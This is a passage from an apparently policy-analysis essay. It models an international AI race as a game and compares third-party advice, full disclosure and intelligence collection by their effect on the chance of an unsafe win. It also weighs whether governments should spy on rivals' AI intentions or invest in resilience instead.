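|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | −4 | −1 |
| Everyone's type, as common knowledge | 0.84 | −2.4 | −1 |
| The third party's advice | 0.744 | −2.72 | −0.39 |

The advice works better than disclosure because it leaves some doubt about a rival's intentions. A cautious player facing a racing rival still holds back two times in three, and each time it does, there is a 30% chance that the race ends safely.

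This harms some cautious players. Half of those told to hold back face a racing rival, and each of them expects −4.8 when it could have had −4 by accelerating. The third party knows that their rivals are racing but does not tell them. Cautious players as a group still do much better than with no information, but they would prefer full disclosure. Racing players gain the most compared with disclosure, because they sometimes outrun a restrained rival. A country that did not yet know which type of government it would have during the race should prefer the advice, which gives it −1.32 on average instead of −1.56.

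The third party also has to learn which players are racing, and it cannot rely on asking them, because racing players would claim to be cautious. It would need evidence that players could not easily fake, such as costly signals. Even the access that embedded evaluators have would not be enough. Vaynman and Volpe warn that monitoring AI could require intrusion into both military and economic secrets, because its civilian and military uses are hard to separate.

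Players must also believe that the third party follows its rule. If it advises holding back in two of every three cases where the rival is racing, cautious players are indifferent between obeying and accelerating. The slightest suspicion that it tells everyone to hold back would then make them ignore it, and every player would race. If it gave that advice in only half of those cases, cautious players would still listen as long as they put the chance of such bias at one in three or less. The unsafe-win probability would then be 0.768 with an honest third party. A real third party would have to give up some safety to keep players listening despite such suspicion.

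The third party would also need excellent security. A cautious player that secretly read its files would raise its own expected payoff by 0.32, so each side would be tempted to break in. If both succeeded, and both knew that both had succeeded, there would be full disclosure and the probability of an unsafe win would be 0.84.

If 60% of players were cautious, the safest rule would be for the third party to advise every cautious player to hold back. This advice would tell them nothing about their rivals, and the unsafe-win probability would stay at 0.496. The third party's main job would then be to keep quiet, even when it knew that a government was counting on restraint from a rival that was racing. Few governments would fund an institution that might withhold such a warning from them.

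### The case for collecting

Governments do not have such a third party, so for now they must choose between collecting intelligence themselves and doing without. The best argument for collecting is that the United States already behaves as if it were in a race. The Straits Times reported that when President Trump agreed to the incident channel, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If the United States is already accelerating out of distrust, alarming news about China can speed it up only a little, but reassuring news might slow it down. Rendall and colleagues think China is not yet set on racing. If good intelligence confirmed this and Washington were willing to act on it, the United States could avoid racing needlessly.

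Ignorance is dangerous too. In her essay, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest risk comes from a long period in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions and may miscalculate. She suggests that a faster race might be more stable if it were also more transparent. In the same collection, Miles Brundage sees speed as the danger, because companies already cut corners to keep up. He also wants verification, which requires information. The results of Jelnov and colleagues support gathering accurate information, since a watcher with very accurate reports attacks much less often than one with mediocre reports.

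If one government or developer abstained, that would not stop others either. In July 2026, former officials told Congress that American agencies had not kept up with Chinese efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). If those efforts succeed, China may learn a lot about American capabilities but still have to guess at American intentions.

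### The case for abstaining

All of this assumes that there is an intention to discover. The Chinese and American governments may not have decided whether they would match a slowdown by the other, in which case spies would have no decision to uncover. A specific offer, such as a joint delay of one kind of training run with inspectors on both sides, would force the other government to decide, and both sides would know its answer.

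Reports on intentions are also likely to be moderately accurate, the level that does the most harm in the models. A government that rewards warnings will tend to receive them, as the KGB did during Operation RYAN. Officials can use an alarming report to argue for sabotaging rivals as well as for speeding up. A government that is holding back and wants the race to stay safe has the most to lose by commissioning reports on intentions.

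A government could instead make its own choice depend less on what its rival intends. Frelinger and Mueller recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against hostile uses of AI, whatever course the race takes. These measures would make second place less frightening. Suppose that, in the worked example, similar measures in both countries reduced the difference between winning and coming second from 10 to 8. A cautious player's threshold would fall from 50% to 25%. If 40% of players were cautious, all the cautious players could then hold back without learning anything about their rivals, and the unsafe-win probability would fall from 1 to about 0.70. That is lower than with either full disclosure or the third party at the original stakes.

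The measures would have to protect both countries. If only the United States became more resilient, a cautious China would still accelerate, because it would need to be 50% sure of American restraint and would see only a 40% chance of it. The United States would expect that and accelerate too. So an American government that chose resilience over spying would have reason to want China to become more resilient as well.
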